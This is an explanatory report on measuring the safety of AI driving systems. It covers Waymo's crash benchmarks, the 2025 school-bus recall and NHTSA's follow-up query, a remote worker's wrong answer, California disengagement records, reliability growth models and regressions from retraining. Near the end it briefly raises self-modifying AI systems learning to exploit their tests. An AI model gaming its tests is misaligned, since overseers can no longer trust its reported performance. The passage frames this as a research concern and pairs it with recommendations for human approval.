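Waymo's cars run different software in 2026 than they did in 2021. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. Waymo answers that dividing the record by software version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It also notes that recent miles dominate the total and that each release must pass tests before it reaches the road. More than a third of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026, and the reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 82% in each data update since December 2025.

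Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week and have about three injury crashes in that distance. A software release that made them as risky as the human benchmark would raise that to about 15, which would be obvious within a week or two. A release that raised the injury rate by half would still be hard to distinguish from chance after a month. One that made serious crashes ten times more common would cause about one every sixteen days. Pooled data can therefore support a claim about Waymo's average over several years, but it can hide a fault in one version, such as the failures to stop for school buses that led to a recall in December 2025.

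The average driver is also an easy benchmark to beat, because some drivers are drunk, distracted or in old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average isn't enough to make a system safe. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol was involved in 41% of American fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious crashes, removing all of them would cut the benchmark, very roughly, from 58 to about 27, compared with Waymo's 3.

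Waymo's advantage is only slightly smaller when it is compared with newer human-driven cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Professional drivers might be a harder benchmark. A 2026 Hunter College report put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) disputes this in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, pointing out that one of the three Waymo crashes counted was the San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla. With so few crashes, the uncertainty in Waymo's count alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so it cannot show which group is safer. Waymo says there is no public data on taxi mileage and crashes for a proper comparison.

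Another objection is that Waymo's early driving has been easy. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it was unfair to compare cars that mostly drive on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less with human driving in general. Adjusting for location partly answers this, because the human benchmark comes from the same neighbourhoods, but it does not match speed limits street by street. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. The benchmark also ignores time of day, which may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since driving late at night is riskier and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. None of the five cities has much snow, so the record gives no failure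 rate for winter driving.

Waymo's cars also travel empty for about half of their miles in California, which lowers injury counts because there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS data, 81% of the Waymos that crashed with nobody inside were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of occupied ones. Waymo's best response to this problem is its airbag data, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

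Waymo's remote staff advise the cars in confusing situations. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, has argued that no safety claim is complete without an account of their role. Waymo points to an outside audit of its remote assistance programme. The measured crash rate reflects the cars and the remote staff working together, so it might not hold if Waymo gave each person many more cars to assist.

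The 82% applies only to city streets because the comparison excludes freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to calculate a reliable rate and plans to report them separately later. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* now provides human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in four states. Collecting enough freeway miles will take Waymo longer because it suspended all freeway driving after California banned its cars from freeways, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

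## Waymo and stopped school buses: measuring whether a fix worked

A fleet's average crash rate can stay low even when a software release introduces a new fault. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found a cause, updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and issued a recall. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

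CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. Waymo reported no collisions from its robotaxis driving around stopped buses. The failures to count are therefore traffic violations, which are much more common than the injuries they could cause.

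### The fault and the fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta with no safety operator on board came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Given how far the fleet drove, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

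Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With that release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Neither the features nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone, since the features predated the release and the new method was meant as an improvement.

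The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into why its cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the fault. A company committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall, and it filed the report eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, so the cars needed no further work.

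### What the bus cameras recorded

The Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so it has the best public count of illegal passes. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports that Waymo's cars had illegally passed district buses 19 times since the school year began, or 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

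Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The later violations are harder to explain. The district counted a 20th by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

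In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo spent four hours there collecting data on the buses' lights with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. Such a session is useful for collecting examples of light patterns, but it is too short to prove a low failure rate. Even if each car had driven up to a bus once a minute without a mistake, the 480 trials would only support an upper limit of about one failure in 160.

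Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). That count starts three months before the faulty release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November. Some of the difference may come from violations that never led to a citation. But Waymo's engineers had noticed an increase, which implies that its cars sometimes passed stopped buses before the August release, so even a perfect fix for this fault would have left the other causes in place.

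### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a past recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, quotes NHTSA as finding that "a majority" of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The filing withholds the total as confidential, so the exact share is unknown. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. It will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

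Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is compatible with the later incidents, which may have happened mostly between November and March or may not have led to citations. The second is possible because NHTSA also counts passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm.

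### Why "most came after" does not settle it

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked well, because Waymo's cars drove many more miles after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025, that is about 18 million miles. In the year between the fix and the query, the cars drove roughly 185 million. If the incident rate per mile had not changed, about ten in eleven incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share was 60%, the rate fell by about 85%.

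That calculation assumes that all the earlier incidents happened during those nine weeks. NHTSA had asked Waymo for incidents going back three years, and by the time the fix was complete the cars had driven nearly 160 million miles. Measured against that longer record, a share of 60% would mean the rate rose by nearly 30%. The same percentage could therefore mean that the cars got much better or somewhat worse, depending on when the earlier incidents happened.

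Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car meets no school buses at midnight in July but may meet several near a school at 7:30 on a school day. The right denominator is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus with its signals on.

Only Waymo could count those encounters across its whole fleet, using its cars' recordings. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With those answers, the agency could calculate a failure rate for each version. Neither the encounter counts nor the failure rates are public.

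### A before-and-after test

Invented numbers show what the test would look like. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 stopped buses illegally in 10,000 encounters before a fix, and 4 in 8,000 encounters after it:

before: 20 / 10,000 = 2.0 violations per 1,000 encounters

after: 4 / 8,000 = 0.5 violations per 1,000 encounters

The violation rate fell by 75% after the fix. Because 44% of the encounters came after the fix, about 11 of the 24 violations would be expected in that period if the fix had done nothing, but only four occurred. With an ineffective fix, four or fewer would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The size of the improvement is much less certain, with a 95% interval from a 25% to a 94% reduction.

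Now suppose the cars had gone through 60,000 encounters after the fix and committed 30 violations. The rate would again be 0.5 per 1,000, a quarter of the rate before the fix, even though 60% of all the violations would have come after it. If there had been only 2,000 encounters after the fix, 4 violations would leave the rate unchanged at 2 per 1,000, although the count fell from 20 to 4.

A before-and-after comparison requires driving conditions and reporting to stay the same. Conditions might change if the fleet expands into a city with wider roads or different buses. Reporting in Austin was probably steady, since every bus already had cameras, but elsewhere the publicity may have led people to report incidents they would once have ignored.

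The choice of "before" period matters too. Waymo's engineers investigated because the rate had risen, so a comparison with September and October measures recovery from a bad release. Finding out whether the cars became safer than they had been in the spring would require a baseline from before the August release.

Austin's real counts allow only a crude version of the test, with school weeks in place of encounters. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to 20 November, then five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. Holidays took up about three of those eight weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 to about 1 per school week. If nothing had changed, a result at least this good would occur about 31% of the time. Counting the holidays as school weeks would lower that to 6%, which could be mistaken for near-proof that the fix worked. Neither calculation accounts for growth in Waymo's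 Austin fleet, which would raise the later rate even if the cars drove no worse.

Waymo's report of no citations since March is much better evidence, if it is complete. Austin's schools were open for more than 20 weeks between March and early November. At one violation a week, a clean record for that long would be practically impossible by luck, especially with a growing fleet. Most likely, the November fix solved part of the problem and later changes solved more of it. But citations could also have stopped because of a change in how police issue them or in where the cars drive during school hours. Waymo could rule these out by publishing its monthly encounters and violations.

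### Human drivers and the same buses

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Austin is a good place to check this because the cameras there record every vehicle that passes a bus. Drivers illegally passed the district's buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year before the cameras were installed, and the number has since fallen to a little over 7,000.

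Waymo's 24 violations are about 1 in 290 of that total. If the 7,000 covers a full year, only about half of it dates from the months of Waymo's 24, and Waymo's share is closer to 1 in 150. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

Waymo's cars may well have made up a smaller share of the city's driving than that. Americans drive about 9,500 miles per person a year, so people in a city of a million drive about 4 billion miles in five months. Waymo's cars drove about 21 million miles in Austin up to June 2026, nearly all of them in the last 18 months. That averages nearly 6 million in five months, or about 1 mile in every 700 driven in the city. On this estimate, Waymo's cars passed buses illegally two to five times as often per mile as human drivers did. The estimate is very rough, since Waymo's cars serve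 only part of the city and may drive more during school hours than most people do. It also includes the weeks when the fault was active, so it neither contradicts nor supports Peña's claim about the updated cars. Waymo has published no rate that would support the claim.

The district's police instead compared repeat citations. About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again, while Waymo received 24 citations. This is an unfair measure of learning for Waymo, because its whole fleet counts as one offender. Most people meet few stopped buses in a semester, so a driver who passed one would rarely be caught twice even without changing. The comparison does reflect a real difference, since a faulty software release puts the same mistake into every car at once, while a careless driver endangers only the children on one route. But Waymo could also correct all its cars within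 two weeks, which nobody can do with 7,000 drivers.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

The violation of 12 January 2026 was unrelated to the fault that Waymo had fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on an Austin street with two lanes in each direction, flashed its red lights and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were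 still out. A car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

The NTSB has not explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. The worker may have seen the bus from a poor angle, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not signalling.

Remote assistance is a safeguard, and like any other it has a probability of failure on demand. In Austin it also caused the failure. The car had stopped correctly and was waiting for a person to answer, and the answer led it to drive on. If nobody had answered, it would have stayed within the law. Koopman had recommended waiting for a person after the Cruise crash, in which remote staff connected too late to stop a car that was already moving.

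A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software never passes a stopped bus on its own, but asks for help in 1 encounter in 10, and the staff wrongly tell it to go in 1 answer in 100:

violations per encounter = 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000

That is half the violation rate before the fix in the earlier example, and changing the driving software would lower it only by reducing the number of questions. Waymo could also train its staff, show them better images, or change how the car uses their answers. The Gothenburg railway signals turned red whenever their two programs disagreed, and a car could likewise stay put unless the software and the worker both found that the bus had finished. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, which matters little when it is empty but can hold up traffic behind it.

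Even under that rule, the software and the worker could make the same mistake, because the worker sees the scene through the car's cameras. Glare or an awkward angle may mislead both.

NHTSA had asked Waymo in December to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Incidents like this one also complicate the recall query, because the November fix may have completely removed the fault it targeted, in which case the January violation isn't evidence against it. The violation still counts toward the rate at which Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, which is what matters to parents, whichever part of the system is responsible.

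### Limits on use

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, which used different kinds of mitigation. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's whole fleet.

One recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection on 8 May 2026, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo changed the software and finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

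The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars drove into them in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, without a collision or injury. One car briefly used the shoulder to try to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo had no software remedy by the end of November, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, described the ban on freeway trips as the temporary remedy.

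Months before the autumn incidents, Waymo had tried to fix a similar problem with software. Six of its cars drove into construction zones on Phoenix freeways in April, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

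A fair comparison of the 13 spring incidents with the 11 in autumn would need Waymo's freeway mileage and the number of closures its cars met, and both are missing. The simple before-and-after test also requires independent incidents, and these were not independent. The 13 happened on only three dates, because several cars with the same software reached the same kind of closure on the same day, so for a statistical test they are closer to three events than to thirteen.

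Stopping freeway driving cuts exposure to zero but leaves the failure rate per freeway mile unchanged, whereas a software fix aims to lower that rate. Waymo doesn't need months of data to know whether stopping works, so it is the right first response to a hazard whose cause is still unclear. Waymo did much the same after a recall over flooded roads. While it worked on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026).

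A limit on use also has drawbacks. Passengers' trips move to city streets or to other vehicles, each with its own crash rate. The company also collects no evidence about the hazard while the limit lasts, so it depends on simulation and closed-course tests again when it lifts the limit. Limits can also fail, as with the Waymo that drove onto a San Francisco freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped there.

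Restricting service to avoid hand signals would hardly be practical, since an officer can start directing traffic at any intersection without notice. School buses are much more predictable. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. That would have prevented nearly all encounters with the district's buses, but it would also have suspended service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025). The district said that Waymo refused its request.

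Waymo could not have given the kind of guarantee the district wanted, and it had reason to think its fix would help. But when it refused to pause, it had evidence from only a few days of full deployment. Its cars passed at least four more stopped school buses in the next two months. A shorter pause, or one limited to streets with bus stops, would have protected children while Waymo counted enough encounters with buses to find out whether the fix worked.

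## California disengagement records: measuring improvement over many updates

A before-and-after comparison like the one for Waymo's school-bus fix works for a single change with enough failures before and after it. Self-driving car companies change their software many times a year, and most changes have effects too small to detect individually. Researchers therefore look for a trend in the failure rate across many updates. Most have used data from California, where companies testing on public roads had to report every disengagement, meaning that a test car left automatic mode and the driver took over.

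### What California recorded

A disengagement occurs when the software detects a problem and hands over control, or when the safety driver takes over because it no longer seems safe to let the car drive. California began requiring reports on both kinds in 2014. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), each company had to submit an annual report giving the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and the number of miles each car drove itself each month.

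Manufacturers normally keep such records secret, but California published them. The records include both failures and miles driven, so anyone could calculate a failure rate. Collisions were a less convenient measure, partly because it is often hard to establish who was responsible. Companies reported only monthly totals until December 2017. After that they reported exact dates, which let statisticians use methods developed for machines that fail, get repaired and fail again. The cars received new software throughout, so the records show how an AI system's failure rate changed over many rounds of repair.

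### Extrapolating from past repairs

Software engineers were using reliability growth models to study repeated repair long before self-driving cars. These models assume that a program contains many faults, each of which causes failures at random times. After each failure, programmers correct the fault that caused it. The time between failures therefore tends to grow, and the models extend that trend into the future.

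Musa and Okumoto published one of the best-known models in 1984. If t is the amount of use so far, then:

expected failures so far = (1/θ₁) × ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t)

current failure rate = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

Here θ₂ is the initial failure rate, and θ₁ is roughly the fraction by which each correction reduces the remaining rate. Suppose a test fleet starts with one failure per 1,000 miles and each correction removes about 5% of the remaining rate. After 20,000 miles the fleet has had about 14 failures and its rate has halved. After 180,000 miles it has had 46, and its rate is a tenth of the initial rate.

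In this model the rate keeps falling towards zero as long as testing continues. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt that this holds for AI, because a learned system may contain errors that no correction removes. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen, which adds together two independent sources of failure, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. With the Musa-Okumoto curve as the falling part, it becomes:

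failure rate = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t) + c

Retraining does not lower the failure rate below the constant c. A language model has the same kind of floor when asked for birthdays that its training text never mentions. In the table, the example fleet has an added floor of 0.05 failures per 1,000 miles.

| Miles driven | Failures corrected | Failures per 1,000 miles, no floor | Failures per 1,000 miles, with floor |
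|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 180,000 | 46 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1,980,000 | 92 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 19,980,000 | 138 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

Early data would not reveal the constant source of failures. In the first 100,000 miles, the fleet would have about 36 failures without it and 41 with it, and such counts vary by about six through chance. By two million miles, five of every six new failures would come from the constant source, so a forecast based on the early trend would be too low by a factor of six.

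### Forecasting Waymo's next disengagement

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. Because the data were monthly totals, they placed each month's events at random points within the month, and repeated this to check that the placement did not affect the results. After each disengagement, each model gave a median distance to the next, which the car had an even chance of exceeding.

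The models disagreed, as growth models commonly do, and researchers have found no reliable way to choose between them by how plausible their assumptions sound. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each model's past forecasts with what had happened. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa and Okumoto's was the least biased. The team then corrected each model's forecasts for its past errors. For instance, if Waymo's cars had fallen short of a model's median forecast 70% of the time, the correction would shorten the model's next forecast.

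After this step, four of the five plotted models roughly agreed, and those four had also forecast the later disengagements better than the fifth. Their estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, which corresponds to an average of about 10,800 miles if disengagements come at random. Waymo's record from December 2017 to November 2019 averaged one disengagement per 12,100 miles. This is close to the estimate, but the two periods overlap, so it isn't an independent test.

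Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan road tests, for example to decide how many miles to schedule, but they do not think anyone should use them to decide whether a car is safe.

### Four companies over two years

Hong and colleagues used the California files to study whether four companies' cars became more reliable between December 2017 and November 2019. Their models allowed each company's failure rate to change over time and adjusted for the miles each car drove. They fitted three standard growth curves and a flexible curve that can bend in any direction, and concluded that reliability had improved overall.

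Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same files in 2026. They totaled each company's disengagements and miles by month and estimated a constant monthly percentage change in the disengagement rate. They also widened the margins of error where the monthly counts varied more than the Poisson model allows. Yili Hong, a statistician at Virginia Tech, is an author of both this study and the earlier one.

| Company | Test cars | Miles | Disengagements | Hong and colleagues: rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Pan and colleagues: change per month |
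|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2%, compatible with no change |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | about 0.6 throughout | +1%, compatible with no change |

For Waymo, the two studies agree that the most likely trend is a fall of 2% a month, or about 40% over two years, but they differ on how certain it is. With the wider margin, the 95% interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Even with the ordinary Poisson margin, the result was borderline. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo would have been to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise's improvement is still clear with the wider margin, which gives an interval from a 69% fall to a 90% fall over the two years.

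Pony AI's rate also fell by more than chance would explain, but the size of the fall is doubtful. In the first 200 days, all of the company's disengagements came from two cars that drove very little, so the starting rate of 10 per 1,000 miles describes only those two cars. Zoox drove so few miles that its flat trend is compatible with anything from a 59% fall to a more than threefold rise.

Waymo's cars may still have been improving. Waymo began with the lowest rate of the four companies, and under the Musa-Okumoto curve a company that has already corrected its most common faults should show the smallest monthly gains. The data would look the same if Waymo's rate were near the lowest level it could reach, or if the rate fell on familiar streets while the company moved its cars to harder ones. The files do not record how difficult the streets were, and two years of data are not enough to tell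 these explanations apart.

### What the count leaves out

Most disengagements are not accidents, and many involve no danger. Zhao and colleagues (2020) list reasons why the disengagement rate is a poor indicator of safety. Drivers take over when they doubt that the car can handle unfamiliar traffic, or when the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations that end well by luck, and nobody counts those. A company can improve its rate without improving safety.

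Drivers' habits also change as the software improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test cars get into ten dangerous situations per 100,000 miles. Drivers step in for nine of them and take over ten times without need, so the company reports 19 disengagements. A year later the cars get into dangerous situations just as often, but the drivers trust them more. They step in for six of the ten and take over only twice without need. The company reports eight disengagements, a fall of 58%, although its cars are no safer and its drivers now miss four dangerous situations instead of one.

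California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release on that year's reports, warns that they are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also exclude miles driven under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service, so a company's most developed cars drop out of the record when they start carrying paying passengers. Two months later, the department adopted the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

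Under the new rules, companies report hard braking, cars that get stuck, and system failures, which are malfunctions that keep the software from driving reliably. The proposed rules defined hard braking as slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a total loss of at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. A car's sensors can measure this, so reports of hard braking depend less on drivers' and companies' judgement.

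The system failure category is more doubtful. The industry asked for it, and it covers only cases where something malfunctions or degrades. A car that misreads a scene and carries on, as Cruise's did in San Francisco, may never register a malfunction. The change also ends a public series that began in 2014, and counts of a different kind of event can't extend its trend.

### Why retraining can bring failures back

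Retraining a neural network to handle one kind of input can change how it responds to others, including some it used to get right, because retraining adjusts the parameters that produce all of its answers. Engineers call the return of an old failure a regression. In ordinary software, correcting a faulty line of code usually leaves the rest of the program working as before.

A made-up example shows how fixing one failure can cause another. A detector scores every object from 0 to 1 for how solid it looks, and the car brakes for anything above 0.5. Steam from a manhole scores 0.6, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Engineers retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of steam, and it learns to score pale, blurred shapes 0.2 lower. Steam now scores 0.4 and the false braking stops. But a person in a grey coat at dusk, who used to score 0.6, now also scores 0.4, and the car no longer brakes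 for them. A programmer could have written an exception for steam alone. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, but this mainly protects the situations they thought to include.

Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image classifier while feeding it deliberately altered images. The classifier's accuracy could fall during retraining and then recover. Waymo had a similar setback on real streets when its August 2025 software release led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

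Regressions violate the assumption in growth models that every correction helps. Suppose that two updates in three cut the failure rate by 10% and the third raises it by 5%. After 30 updates the rate has fallen by about 80%, and any growth model would fit the record well. But the latest version still has a one-in-three chance of being worse than the one before it. For safety, the forecast needs to be right about the version now on the road. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model based on earlier versions cannot detect a bad update until failures start to arrive sooner than expected.

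How soon a company can detect a worse update depends on how common the failures are. Waymo's test cars had about nine disengagements a month in 2017 to 2019. If an update had doubled that rate, Waymo would probably have needed about two months of data to be reasonably sure of it. Zoox, with two or three a month, would have needed nearly eight months. A company that releases software every few weeks would have replaced the bad version by then, perhaps without knowing it was bad. Crashes are much rarer, so detecting a change in their rate takes far longer.

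Developers can look for regressions before release by running each new version in simulation and on a library of past failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tests could help support a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Their conservative Bayesian method needs that claim before it can count miles driven by the old version as evidence. They think a general argument that every update makes the system safer has yet to be invented and may not be feasible. A library covers only failures that someone has already found, so it can miss regressions in situations that no one has recorded.

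Pan and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems begin to modify themselves. An update that the system keeps can damage abilities it already had, and a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test. They recommend treating each self-made change as a repair, which means recording the old version, testing the change independently, comparing failure rates before and after, and requiring human approval for important changes.

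### The curse of rarity

Even without regressions, each improvement takes more data than the last. In the Musa-Okumoto example, every tenfold reduction in the failure rate required about 46 corrections. The first 46 failures took 180,000 miles to appear, the next 46 took 1.8 million, and the 46 after that took 18 million. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The events that matter for safety are so rare that most of the data a company collects contains almost no information about them.

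Liu and Feng put the rate of disengagements in California in 2021 at about one per 50,000 miles. Human drivers have a fatal accident roughly once per 100 million miles, which is 2,000 times rarer. At those rates, companies would have had about 180 disengagements in the 9 million miles they drove in California tests in the year to November 2025. Human drivers covering the same distance every year would have a fatal accident about once in 11 years.

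Rarity also slows the learning itself. A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program runs it on a sample of examples, estimates which change to its parameters would help most, and makes that change. If only a small share of the examples, written ρ, involves danger, the rest add noise to the estimate without telling the network anything about danger. Liu and Feng proved that:

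variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical examples

The proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones, which the paper describes as realistic early in training, when the parameters are still close to random.

Suppose one moment of driving in a million is critical, and 100 critical moments are enough to estimate the right change to within 10%. A fleet has to record 100 million moments to collect them. If its engineers can pick out those 100 and discard the rest, that is enough data. If they train on everything, ordinary driving adds so much noise that the same precision takes a million times as much data, or 100 trillion moments. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* describes this growth as exponential, but in the theorem an event that is ten times rarer makes the variance only ten times larger.

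Liu and Feng recommend training only on critical moments, but these are hard to identify. The data must include near misses as well as crashes, because a network that sees only crashes never learns what a successful escape looks like. Most of a crash recording is also useless, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

In 2022, Liu and Feng wrote that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers. Waymo's crash record no longer supports that judgement, at least for injuries on city streets, so the curse of rarity has slowed progress but not stopped it. Its effects can still be seen in unusual situations. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) describe roadworks as a persistent failure of commercial driving systems. That same year, Waymo twice restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed lanes.

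Ghosh and colleagues converted dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulations. They trained five driving programs on a million scenarios without these roadworks, then tested them on 2,201 scenes from 17 cities. The simulator gave each program the exact position of every object, so any mistake came from its choice of path. It scored their driving out of 100, taking account of collisions, progress and comfort. Ghosh and colleagues kept only scenes in which the recorded human driver scored above 90.

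The three programs that relied only on learning scored between 18 and 33. One of them collided in about half the scenes, and another avoided most collisions largely by making little progress. A program built on hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5. All five struggled with lane changes that the roadworks required. When Ghosh and colleagues relaxed the scoring to let the programs use any lane on the map, the combined program's rate of leaving the permitted road area fell from 18% to 1%.

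These are research programs, so the scores do not measure any company's cars. The scores suggest that hand-written rules carry over to rare situations better than behavior learned from common ones. Ghosh and colleagues think that learned programs would benefit from more examples of roadworks. Dashcams could supply them cheaply, because millions of ordinary drivers pass roadworks that a test fleet seldom meets. But the drivers in these videos all got through without causing an incident, so the recordings lack the crashes that Liu and Feng think are needed along with near misses.

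## Conversations about suicide and psychosis in ChatGPT: measuring a rare harm

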